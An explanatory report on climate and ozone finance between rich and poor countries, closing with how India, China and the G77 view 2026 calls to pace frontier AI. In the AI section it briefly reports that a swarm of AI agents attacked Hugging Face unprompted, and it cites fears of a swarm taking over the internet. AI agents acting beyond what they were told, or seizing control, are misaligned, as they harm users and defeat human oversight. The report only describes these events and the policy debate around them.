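The two totals measure different things, so neither is wrong. A solar farm earns money and can repay a loan, so a large cheap loan may be exactly what it needs, and Oxfam's method makes that help look small. A sea wall earns nothing, so a government that borrows to build one has to repay the loan out of taxes, for damage it did little to cause. In that case, the loan's face value overstates the help. Mint's *COP31's failure* argues that commercial loans, cheap loans and grants put quite different costs and risks on a country already short of money.

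The money also went mainly to middle-income countries. According to OECD figures reported by news.at, support for low-income countries fell from 11.1 billion dollars in 2022 to 8.4 billion in 2023 and recovered only to 9.6 billion in 2024, even though the total was rising. About two-thirds of the money went to cutting emissions and a quarter to adaptation, meaning protection against floods, droughts and other effects of warming. Most of it also failed to meet the Founex experts' old condition that it be additional to existing aid. CARE, another aid charity, estimated in 2023 that 93 per cent of the climate finance of the previous decade came from aid budgets.

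### The new goal and India's objection

Governments agreed on a successor at COP29 in Baku in November 2024. Developing countries are to receive at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Developing countries had asked for 1.3 trillion a year. The decision also calls on "all actors" to work towards that amount from public and private sources.

The new goal of $300 billion is nominally three times the old one, but the real increase is smaller. Inflation will have offset a good part of it by 2035, and the counting rules are looser. The OECD had counted only the share of the development banks' lending that it could attribute to rich countries, while the new goal can include all of the banks' climate lending, even though China, India and other borrowers are also shareholders. The total would have to grow by about 7.4 per cent a year from $137 billion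 in 2024 to reach the goal by 2035.

The conference's president, Mukhtar Babayev of Azerbaijan, gavelled through the decision before India could speak. Chandni Raina, an adviser in India's finance ministry, then told the hall that India had asked to speak beforehand and had been ignored. She called the document an "optical illusion" and the money "a paltry sum", but the decision stood. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025) records that the G77 and China were still calling $300 billion insufficient at the opening of COP30 a year later.

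Raina objected to both the size of the sum and how it was adopted. More money would answer the first objection, but the second was about being overruled, much as Nicaragua's delegate was in Paris in 2015.

### A fund for damage that has already happened

Small island states had asked since the early 1990s for help with losses that no adaptation can prevent, such as land submerged by the sea. Rich countries resisted because they feared claims for compensation. They agreed to a fund at COP27 in 2022 and opened it a year later in Dubai, on the understanding that it involved no liability. The United States had taken the same position on liability at Rio.

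The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage received pledges of a little under 800 million dollars in its first two years, but only about half had arrived by late 2025. Its first call for proposals offered 250 million, in grants of 5 to 20 million each. By COP31, according to Daily Sabah, 119 developing countries had submitted 176 requests for about 2.8 billion, eleven times the amount on offer. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to a calculation that the 20 million Nepal requested would cover 0.7 per cent of the cost of its floods. Down To Earth reported no new pledges for loss and damage at COP31.

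### The coal partnerships

Donors tried a more concrete bargain with South Africa in 2021. Under the first Just Energy Transition Partnership, France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the EU offered 8.5 billion dollars over three to five years to help it move from coal to cleaner power and support its coal regions. Similar donor groups, with Japan in a leading role, offered Indonesia 20 billion dollars and Vietnam 15.5 billion in late 2022. Private banks were supposed to provide about half the money in both of these later deals.

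These partnerships are the closest thing in climate diplomacy to a contract between named payers and a named recipient, but the payments have been slow. South Africa's partners later raised their offers to nearly 14 billion dollars in total, and by mid-2025 had paid out roughly a fifth of it, mainly as loans to the national treasury. Donors had approved a little over 1 billion dollars for Indonesia by early 2025. Vietnam signed its first project loans only around then, for at most a few hundred million dollars. Grants made up about 4 per cent of the original South African offer and under 1 per cent of the Indonesian one.

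In March 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from all three partnerships. Hashim Djojohadikusumo, the Indonesian president's brother and climate envoy, had already called his country's deal a failure and complained that no American money had arrived.

Donors have grounds for complaint too. Lenders can't finance a wind farm until the country has rules that let the farm's owner sell the power, and Vietnam and Indonesia were slow to write them. South Africa, short of electricity, put off closing three old coal plants until 2030. But donors were asking recipients to retire working power stations in exchange for loans, some at close to market rates. A loan can pay for a new solar farm, but it is a poor way to compensate a coal town for losing its main employer.

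### The collapse at Antalya

By 2026 climate money was shrinking. Official development aid, the source of most public climate finance, fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, expected a further fall of 6.9 per cent in 2026. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated that new public pledges of climate money had dropped by more than 70 per cent during the year. Britain announced that it would turn some climate grants into loans and use the savings to help pay for a cap on bus fares. Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2026), in *Bonn climate talks*, reported that many diplomats complained of weakened trust after two weeks of preparatory talks in June, and that finance was among the main causes of tension. In late October the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said any conversation about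 new money was "dead in the water".

At COP31, which Turkey hosted in Antalya in November and where Australia led the negotiations, developing countries wanted a specific figure for adaptation finance. A year earlier, COP30 had called for efforts to "at least triple" this finance by 2035, but as Dawn's *‘Implementation COP’ fails to live up to its name* pointed out, governments had set no baseline. Tripling the 2019 level of roughly $20 billion would give $60 billion a year. The African Group wanted to triple the $40 billion that rich countries had promised for 2025, which would give $120 billion. The UN Environment Programme puts the need at about $305 billion.

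The presidency gathered the main political points in two texts, together called the Antalya Pact. The first draft named 120 billion dollars a year for adaptation and asked countries to phase out fossil fuels faster. The second draft dropped the 120 billion, and the fossil fuel language was removed on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal*. The final draft restored neither. On fossil fuels, it merely recalled "in its entirety" the outcome of COP28 in Dubai, the 2023 decision in which governments first agreed to transition away from fossil fuels in their energy systems. It also promoted capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, on a scale of billions of tonnes by 2035.

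The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries, including Panama and the Marshall Islands, rejected the draft. The EU objected that it left out fossil fuels, weakened earlier commitments and gave carbon capture too much prominence. India spoke for the Like-minded Developing Countries, the group that had fought over "shall" in Paris. It said the group had reservations but was prepared to move forward. On Sunday 22 November, about 44 hours after the talks should have ended, the conference's Turkish president, Murat Kurum, announced there was no consensus.

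The participants disagree about whose fault this was. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out and put pressure on at least one developing country. They reject the EU's claim that 130 countries supported it, and count more than 100 developing countries that did not support its request. The two counts probably refer to different things, since there are fewer than 200 members. Hindustan Times gives 130 as the number that wanted to restate the Dubai pledge, while Chatterjee and Kung are describing support for a "roadmap" for carrying it out, which is a bigger step. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU had then objected to the provisions on trade. If so, the dispute over the EU's border charge may also have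 played a part.

Some of the poorest and most exposed countries sided with the EU at Antalya, so the dispute was not one of rich countries against poor ones. But the ladder-kicking charge still came up. One developing country's negotiator complained in a closed meeting that European governments were turning to Africa for gas while asking others to give up fossil fuels. At the closing session, India's delegate asked "Whose emissions?" about a line in the draft saying that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5 degrees.

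The hardest question for the EU, which Mint raises, is how it could insist on a faster transition while ruling out new money for the countries that would have to make it. The EU can truthfully answer that it is still a large donor, and that Saudi Arabia and Russia, neither of them poor, were the firmest opponents of stronger language, but that doesn't help Ghana. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* quotes Ghana's environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, who said on behalf of the African Group that "a commitment without a baseline cannot be called finance".

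### What governments did adopt

Governments decide each agenda item separately, so the failure of the pact did not undo the other decisions. Daily Sabah counts 46 adopted decisions, and the presidency counts 36 agreed agenda items. Some items produce more than one decision.

| Subject | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Climate finance | Terms of a two-year work programme for 2027–2028 | Any new sum |
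| Adaptation | A task force on 59 indicators of progress; the Adaptation Fund moves from Kyoto to Paris | A baseline for the tripling |
| Workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels | An existing work programme continues to November 2029 | The functions and governance of a new support mechanism |
| Cutting emissions | No decision on the main work programme | The targets for electricity and carbon capture |
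| Technology | The UN Environment Programme hosts an advice centre | Guaranteed funding |

The finance programme comes closest to what India and others had asked for, which was two years of talks about Article 9.1, the duty of developed countries to pay. According to Libnanews, the decision instead set a schedule under which governments can send in comments until 28 February 2027, workshops will follow, and the parties will review the work at the end of 2027 and again in 2028. The programme covers climate finance in general, including the Article 9 duty, and creates no fund. The technology centre's 106 million dollars for five years is likewise an estimated cost that nobody has yet paid.

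The Adaptation Fund's move settles a long dispute, and developing countries keep their majority on its 17-member board. They gain control, but over very little money. Donors at Antalya pledged about $50 million to the fund, which is trying to raise at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029 (Down To Earth, 2026).

Some reports credited the summit with more than this. Business Today's *COP31 promises to triple adaptation finance by 2035* presented the tripling, the call for options on a baseline and a new Antalya–Addis Ababa road map on adaptation money as results, but all three were in the rejected draft. The road map and the call for baseline options were lost with that draft, and negotiators also removed the wording about a baseline from the separate adaptation decision. The call to triple adaptation finance still stands, but only because COP30 had already made it. The electricity target, 35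 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, remains as a voluntary pledge that around 80 countries have signed. COP32, in Addis Ababa in November 2027, will take up much of what remains unsettled.

### Does fairness make people cooperate?

The history suggests that broken or vague promises increase mistrust, but it can't show what would have happened if rich countries had paid on time. Laboratory games allow a cleaner comparison, though in a very simplified setting.

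Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues published an experiment with 240 German students in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011. The students played in groups of six. Each player began with 40 euros and could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120 euros, everybody in the group kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50 per cent chance that they all lost what they had left.

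To create inequality, the researchers fixed the first three rounds. In some groups, all six players paid 2 euros a round. In others, three players paid nothing and three paid 4 euros a round, so when the free choices began, half the group had 40 euros and the other half had 28. Both kinds of group had paid in 36 euros by then. The richer players were in the position of countries that have contributed little so far and have more to spend. For everyone to finish with 20 euros, each richer player would have to pay another 20 and each poorer player only 8.

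Half of the equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal ones did. In another version, players could announce non-binding pledges, and seven of the ten equal groups and six of the ten unequal ones succeeded. In the successful unequal groups, the richer players generally gave more early on and closed the gap.

This fits the convention's idea that developed countries should "take the lead". But with only ten groups in each version, a gap between five successes and two could easily be chance. The players were students from one country, they all faced the same risk, and none of them could pay another. In reality the poorest countries stand to lose most, and in a later game by Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West (2013), groups did especially badly when the rich players also faced less risk.

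Surveys have mostly asked the people who would pay. Robert Gampfer, Thomas Bernauer and Aya Kachi (2014) asked people in the United States and Germany to choose between pairs of imaginary climate funds for developing countries. The funds differed at random in features such as their cost, who made the decisions and how much other countries gave, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature. Support was higher when other rich countries also paid a substantial share, and when donors and recipients decided together. The second result is encouraging because recipients have also asked for a vote.

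Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch tested support for a much more ambitious scheme, a modern relative of Agarwal and Narain's tradeable permits, in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025). It would cap the world's emissions, sell the permits and pay every adult worldwide an equal share of the proceeds, about 30 dollars a month. The researchers told Americans that this would cost the typical person there 85 dollars a month, and 54 per cent still supported it. In France, Germany, Spain and Britain, 76 per cent of people supported it. The surveys covered 8,000 people.

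People may say they support the scheme to look generous. To check, the researchers gave some respondents a list of policies that included the scheme and gave others the list without it. They asked only how many of the policies each person supported, so nobody had to reveal an opinion on any single one. Comparing the two groups' answers showed about the same level of support as the direct question. But no party has campaigned against the scheme, and voters who accept 85 dollars a month in a questionnaire may change their minds once opponents advertise against it, as American industry did before Kyoto.

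Very little of this research concerns the people whose mistrust is at issue. The paper by Fabre and his colleagues also draws on a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, including India, Indonesia and South Africa, and support for global schemes was generally higher in middle-income countries than in rich ones. But the questions were about whether people wanted such a policy. Nobody seems to have tracked whether officials or the public in recipient countries trust donors more once the money arrives.

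The available evidence is only a rough comparison of dates. Rich countries met the $100 billion goal from 2022 onwards, yet developing countries complained as bitterly as before in Baku, Bonn and Antalya. This could mean that money does little for trust. It is at least as likely that this was a poor test, because the money came late, the poorest countries received less of it in 2024 than in 2022, most of it has to be repaid, and by the time the OECD confirmed in May 2024 that the goal had been met, countries were already arguing about the next promise.

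## Why did poorer countries accept the limits in the ozone treaty?

Poorer countries accepted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals because richer countries agreed to go first, pay the extra cost and share control of the money, and because they would have lost trade by staying outside the treaty. China and India had turned down an earlier version of the deal, for much the same reasons they later gave in the climate talks.

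The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, limits CFCs and related chemicals, which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents. The gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years.

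### Why China and India stayed out

India was absent from the Montreal conference and China did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Both objected mainly that others had caused the problem. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, notes that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people at the time but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. That was more than 20 times as much per person as in developing countries. Indian officials also feared having to buy the replacement chemicals from foreign companies, which they regarded as "green imperialism".

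The ten extra years came with a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. Americans were using more than a kilogram each, so even after halving their use they would be allowed about twice as much as Indians ever would be. The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989) reported that in March 1989 Liu Ming-pu, a senior Chinese environmental official, called for a "more equitable formula". China proposed that the big CFC makers in rich countries pay for a fund to give poorer countries the substitutes for free.

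China and India had a strong bargaining position because even the treaty's low ceiling left them a lot of room to grow. Under it, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, and India's 850 million about 255,000. The world was using roughly 1.1 million tonnes in 1986, so halving the rich countries' use would have saved a little under 500,000. China and India could therefore have cancelled the whole cut while staying within the treaty's limits.

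### The London meeting

The members renegotiated the treaty in London in June 1990. The United States, which would pay a quarter of a proposed fund for developing countries, wanted a permanent seat on its board. Stephen Yong of Malaysia replied that developing countries would not accept "environmental colonialism in whatever form it may appear", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rich-Poor Breach Slows Ozone Accord* (1990).

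A dispute over patents almost wrecked the talks. Chemical companies had spent millions developing substitutes and did not want to help foreign competitors make them. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the rich countries to sell the technology or change their patent laws. Negotiators settled on vague wording that both sides could accept. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), India's representative said on the last day that the original protocol had discriminated against developing countries but that the new text met many of her country's concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend the amended treaty at home. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

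The donors had offered poorer countries money to accept the limits. The fund's first budget was 160 million dollars over three years, and it could rise to 240 million. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, said Britain would give at least 9 million, or up to 15 million if other major consumers joined.

### How the bargain works

The treaty's easier terms, set out in UNEP's *Article 5*, cover any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main CFCs and halons (fire-extinguishing chemicals) when it joined or at any time before 1999. Developing countries above that level had to follow the rich countries' timetable and pay contributions. The first scale of contributions, in UNEP's *Annex IV*, included Bahrain, Malta, Panama, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates' bill was 119,253 dollars a year, whereas the climate convention has never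 obliged them to pay anything.

A country that passed the test could delay each cut by ten years. Its cuts were measured from its average use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. The rich countries later moved their deadline for ending CFCs up to 1996, while developing countries kept their 2010 deadline.

The money comes through the Multilateral Fund. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, the fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, and the contributions must be additional to other aid. Each donor's share follows from the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. In the first three years the United States paid 25 per cent, and the other payers divided the rest:

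share = 75% × (country's UN share ÷ combined UN shares of all payers except the United States)

Japan's UN share was 11.38 per cent and the combined figure was 63.73, so Japan owed 13.39 per cent of the fund, or about 7.1 million dollars a year.

The fund's board has seven developing and seven developed countries, and each group chooses its own members. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. The United States did not get a permanent seat, although the developed countries chose it as one of their first seven members. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, an academic case study, calls the equal voting "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries.

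Article 5 also states that developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. Governments put nearly the same words into Article 4.7 of the climate convention two years later, but the ozone treaty also has a procedure for applying them. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate notifies the secretariat, and the members must consider its case at their next meeting. Until they do, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

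The last part of the bargain restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban their import from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the treaty's limits. Duncan Brack, who has studied these provisions, found that negotiators later disagreed about whether their main purpose was to make countries join or to stop CFC factories from moving to non-members.

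### Paying for a factory

Suppose a locally owned factory in India makes 200,000 refrigerators a year. It uses one CFC as the coolant and another to make the insulating foam, one kilogram per refrigerator in total. The owner wants to change both chemicals and enlarge the assembly line at the same time. The fund pays:

incremental cost = cost of conversion + extra running costs for a limited period − savings

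| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Equipment for filling and leak-testing with the new coolant | 900,000 |
| New foam machinery, with fire protection | 1,200,000 |
| Designs, licences and training | 300,000 |
| Dearer coolant for one year, at 1.50 per refrigerator | 300,000 |
| Cheaper foam chemical for one year, at 0.50 per refrigerator | −100,000 |
| Incremental cost | 2,600,000 |
| Larger assembly line | Not covered |

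The board also checks that the project is good value. This project ends the use of 200 tonnes of CFCs a year at 13 dollars a kilogram, just under the ceiling of 13.76 dollars the board set for household refrigerators in the 1990s. If a company from a rich country owned a fifth of the factory, the fund would pay a fifth less.

Small businesses often fared badly under this rule. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, an Indian critique, gives the example of a small firm that fills spray cans and wants to switch to hydrocarbon gases. These gases cost less than CFCs, so the expected savings could cancel much of the grant. But the gases are flammable, and the owner could not afford the safety measures needed to use them.

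### What the fund paid for

Donors paid slowly at first. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an American official called the delays "serious". At the members' 1992 meeting, a speaker complained that a great many countries had not paid. India had expected about 2 billion dollars but had received little more than 10 million by the mid-1990s, according to the India Environment Portal. Its total has since reached 345 million. Chinese companies have received more than a billion dollars, over a third of all the money at the time of the count, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

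By 2025 donors had pledged 5.14 billion dollars, the board had approved 4.49 billion and the fund had paid out 3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. In 1990 developing countries had estimated that switching would cost 2 to 7 billion. The money has helped to end 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The approved money comes to about 9 dollars a kilogram, but this is a rough figure because the tonnage adds production and consumption together and some of the money went to other gases.

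Compliance has been high. Developing countries have stopped using CFCs except for small permitted uses, and China and India closed most of their CFC production two or three years before the 2010 deadline. Developing countries as a group are also ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, the weaker ozone-destroying gases that first replaced CFCs, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). The agency, a campaign group, complained that the fund was spending its money too slowly.

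The worst known breach was in China. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced around half of the rise to eastern China, where foam makers were illegally buying the chemical. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

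### DuPont's interest

The suspicion about motive had some basis. The American company DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years, but it backed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial advantage. Many companies could make CFCs, which were cheap, but only a few had the expertise to make the substitutes. Customers had no reason to pay several times as much for a coolant that worked no better unless governments banned the old one.

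Developing countries had specific grounds for complaint. Jayashree Watal, who studied India's experience, reported that a foreign company asked $25 million for the technology to make HFC-134a, the main new coolant. The rules also stopped India's CFC makers from exporting to other developing countries, while producers in rich countries had an extra allowance for such exports. The treaty's members relaxed this restriction at the end of 1995. In 1994 a writer in Down To Earth asked whether the treaty was "a clever trap" set for poorer countries by multinational companies.

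DuPont's profits were not necessarily the reason for the treaty. The ozone hole was real, and the limits applied first to the countries where DuPont sold most of its CFCs. The treaty could also succeed despite the suspicion, because the fund paid for licences and developing countries could veto the fund's spending. The dependence that India feared was also temporary. China is now the largest maker of the newer coolants, and SRF, an Indian company that sent observers to the London meeting, developed its own process for HFC-134a.

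### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut them under the Montreal Protocol. India had resisted such talks because the alternatives were expensive, still under patent or not yet proven safe, as Sethi, in *Refrigerant gases, climate change and India*, reported. The compromise divided developing countries into two groups. China, Brazil and most African countries are in the first, while India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states are in the second. The percentages show how much each country may use, compared with its own baseline:

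| | Most developed countries | Developing, group 1 | Developing, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Intermediate limit | 30% from 2029 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Group 1's baseline depends partly on HFC use in 2020 to 2022, and group 2's on use in 2024 to 2026. The later years allow for several more years of growth in India's air conditioner sales, but they also reward a country for using more HFCs before its limit begins.

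The second group shows that bargaining power matters as well as need. Qatar and Kuwait are far richer than Ethiopia, yet they have more time to comply. They depend heavily on air conditioning, but the amendment already has a separate exemption for very hot countries. Even so, Kigali set binding limits on a group of greenhouse gases for India, China and the Gulf states, which the climate treaties have never done.

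### What climate change lacked

The most important difference from the climate case was that substitutes for CFCs were almost ready, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. The Los Angeles Times article *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating* (1990) reported that American and European manufacturers were close to marketing HCFCs, which do about a tenth as much damage to ozone as CFCs. There were also few producers. In 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, so their governments could control the chemicals at the source. When governments wrote the climate convention, by contrast, fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and had no cheap replacement.

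The cost was also modest. In its whole history, the fund has paid out less than 4 per cent of the climate finance that rich countries reported for 2022. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the law professor Cass Sunstein cited official estimates that Montreal would cost the United States 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of more than 3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. For Kyoto, the estimates he used were 325 billion in costs to the United States and 12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of the damage from warming are much higher, but in the 1990s an American president could justify the ozone treaty to voters on self-interest alone.

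The low cost also explains why donors accepted fixed shares. An American delegate in London said his government did not want "a siphon into the U.S. Treasury", and the United States agreed to contribute only if the sums were limited and reasonably predictable. Fixed shares would have made it easier to see who was responsible for the shortfalls in climate finance, but governments would have been much less willing to commit to them when the total was 100 billion dollars a year.

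The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to assess. In a January 1988 cable, *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the U.S. State Department told its embassies in Beijing and New Delhi to point out that members would ban imports of CFCs and of products containing them. The cable also mentioned the ten-year grace period. The threat and the grace period were not enough for China and India, which stayed out for another two and a half years, until the rich countries agreed to pay. Pfluger similarly concludes that payments were the main reason both countries joined, though India also wanted to avoid the sanctions. South Korea is better evidence that the threat worked, because it exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and took no money from the fund.

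Countries have not agreed on an equivalent for climate change. The EU's carbon border charge has some of the same effect, but the EU imposed it alone and keeps the revenue. A steel exporter cannot vote on the rules or apply to a fund for the cost of a cleaner furnace.

Poor countries' own interest in a solution cannot explain why they accepted limits more readily for ozone than for climate. Skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer mainly threatened people with fair skin, while warming does the most harm in poor countries. If willingness to accept limits depended mainly on the expected harm, climate limits should have been easier to agree on. The price of complying and who paid it seem to have mattered more.

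Some European governments wanted the ozone fund to be a model for the climate treaty. The United States did not, and the last paragraph of Article 10 states that the fund sets no precedent for other environmental issues.

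## Do developing countries see calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold them back?

Few developing countries have publicly accused the advocates of an AI slowdown of trying to hold them back. China has done so, mainly on its own behalf. India's government regards a slowdown as a matter for other countries, and the G77 complains that its members have too little computing power, money and influence to take part in AI at all. Nobody has yet asked these countries to accept a limit, which probably explains much of their calm. The 2026 calls for a slowdown came from people who work at American AI companies, and the American president rejected them.

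### What the advocates asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

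About six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did ask for one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because models had begun to help build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two of safety research, he thought, would greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

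- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in their way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei described four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

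Amodei wanted to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and did not propose to halt training. The Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that he described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" and called for continued restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

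The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed him, but Donald Trump did not, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins." In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for American legislation, including speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but still wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

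### India is not at the frontier

Officials in India's IT ministry responded within days, telling the Press Trust of India that there was "no reason" to pause the country's AI research because India was not at the frontier, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*. They said the government was concentrating on applications and on models suited to Indian needs. The officials were unnamed, so their comments are a good indication of the government's thinking but not a formal position.

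The phrase in CNA's headline comes from Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute and was talking about slowing adoption inside India. For most Indian workers, he said, "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much." Amodei wants companies to improve the most capable models more slowly. The two views are compatible, since an Indian hospital could adopt today's models as fast as it liked while a company in San Francisco spent an extra year testing the next one.

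India has strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. Its technology and business services industry earned about 315 billion dollars in the last financial year, and multinational companies employ about 2.36 million people in their offices there. Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research, an advisory firm, told CNA that foreign clients already expect faster and cheaper work, and may take their business elsewhere if Indian companies fall behind.

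The World Bank's estimates suggest that poorer countries generally have more to gain than to lose from generative AI. According to *The AI challenge*, an Indian Express column on the bank's 2026 World Development Report, the technology could automate much of the work in 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich ones. It could make a further 16.2 per cent of jobs meaningfully more productive, not far below the 18.7 per cent in rich countries. India's young programmers may be an exception. Ghosh said that Indian technology companies used to hire many graduates for testing and basic coding, and now hire fewer.

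Some of the most useful AI applications do not depend on frontier models. At the launch of the World Bank report in New Delhi, its chief economist, Michael Kremer, praised India's monsoon forecasts. The government tested several AI models, some openly available, combined them and sent the results to millions of farmers. The forecasts correctly predicted the unusual monsoon of 2025, and Ethiopia is now copying the approach, according to IANS's *India’s progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing economies*. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, added that AI advice by telephone had raised sugarcane yields in one district by 40 per cent, though this is the government's own figure.

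This weakens the complaint that a slowdown would have the effect of holding poorer countries back, but does not remove it. AI companies tend to sell a given level of ability much more cheaply a year or two after they first reach it, and people with little money wait for the cheap version. A delay at the frontier would eventually reach them too, though it would probably matter less than other obstacles to adoption. Vijay Prashad, an Indian historian who runs the Tricontinental Institute for Social Research, told a conference in Beijing in October that some people in Kenya have no electricity to charge a telephone.

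India's relaxed attitude also depends on its being behind. By July 2026 the government's AI programme had allocated 9.3 million hours of time on AI chips, according to Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. Suppose that Indian developers had spent all of it on one model, using Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in training:

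9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

A 2025 California law counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. If the Indian government had put its whole public allocation into one model instead of spreading it over many projects, it would have reached about an eighth of that threshold. A company with 100,000 such chips, as Elon Musk's xAI had at one site in 2024, could use the same number of chip-hours in four days.

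But the Indian company Sarvam, whose largest model has 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), plans one with a trillion. A rough rule for the computation needed is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold. A model that used only some of its parameters at each step, as many recent models do, would need several times fewer. Either way, a threshold that did not affect any Indian company in 2026 could affect one soon, and the Indian government might then view a slowdown differently.

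Some Indian entrepreneurs are already wary of calls to slow AI. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, said India should not wait for a global agreement to slow down, which he considered unlikely. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar took the warnings about AI seriously and called AI a "weapon system", but he concluded that India should speed up and build its own defences. Kumari suggested that India could use a slower period at the frontier to close gaps at home.

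### Complaints about being shut out

The fullest statement of the developing countries' common position predates the calls for a slowdown. Uruguay's delegation gave it on behalf of the G77 and China at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It said that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise were highly concentrated, and that developing countries needed to be able to shape the technology as well as use it. The bloc asked for training, technology transfer and finance, and wanted the UN to judge the dialogue by how many countries obtained them.

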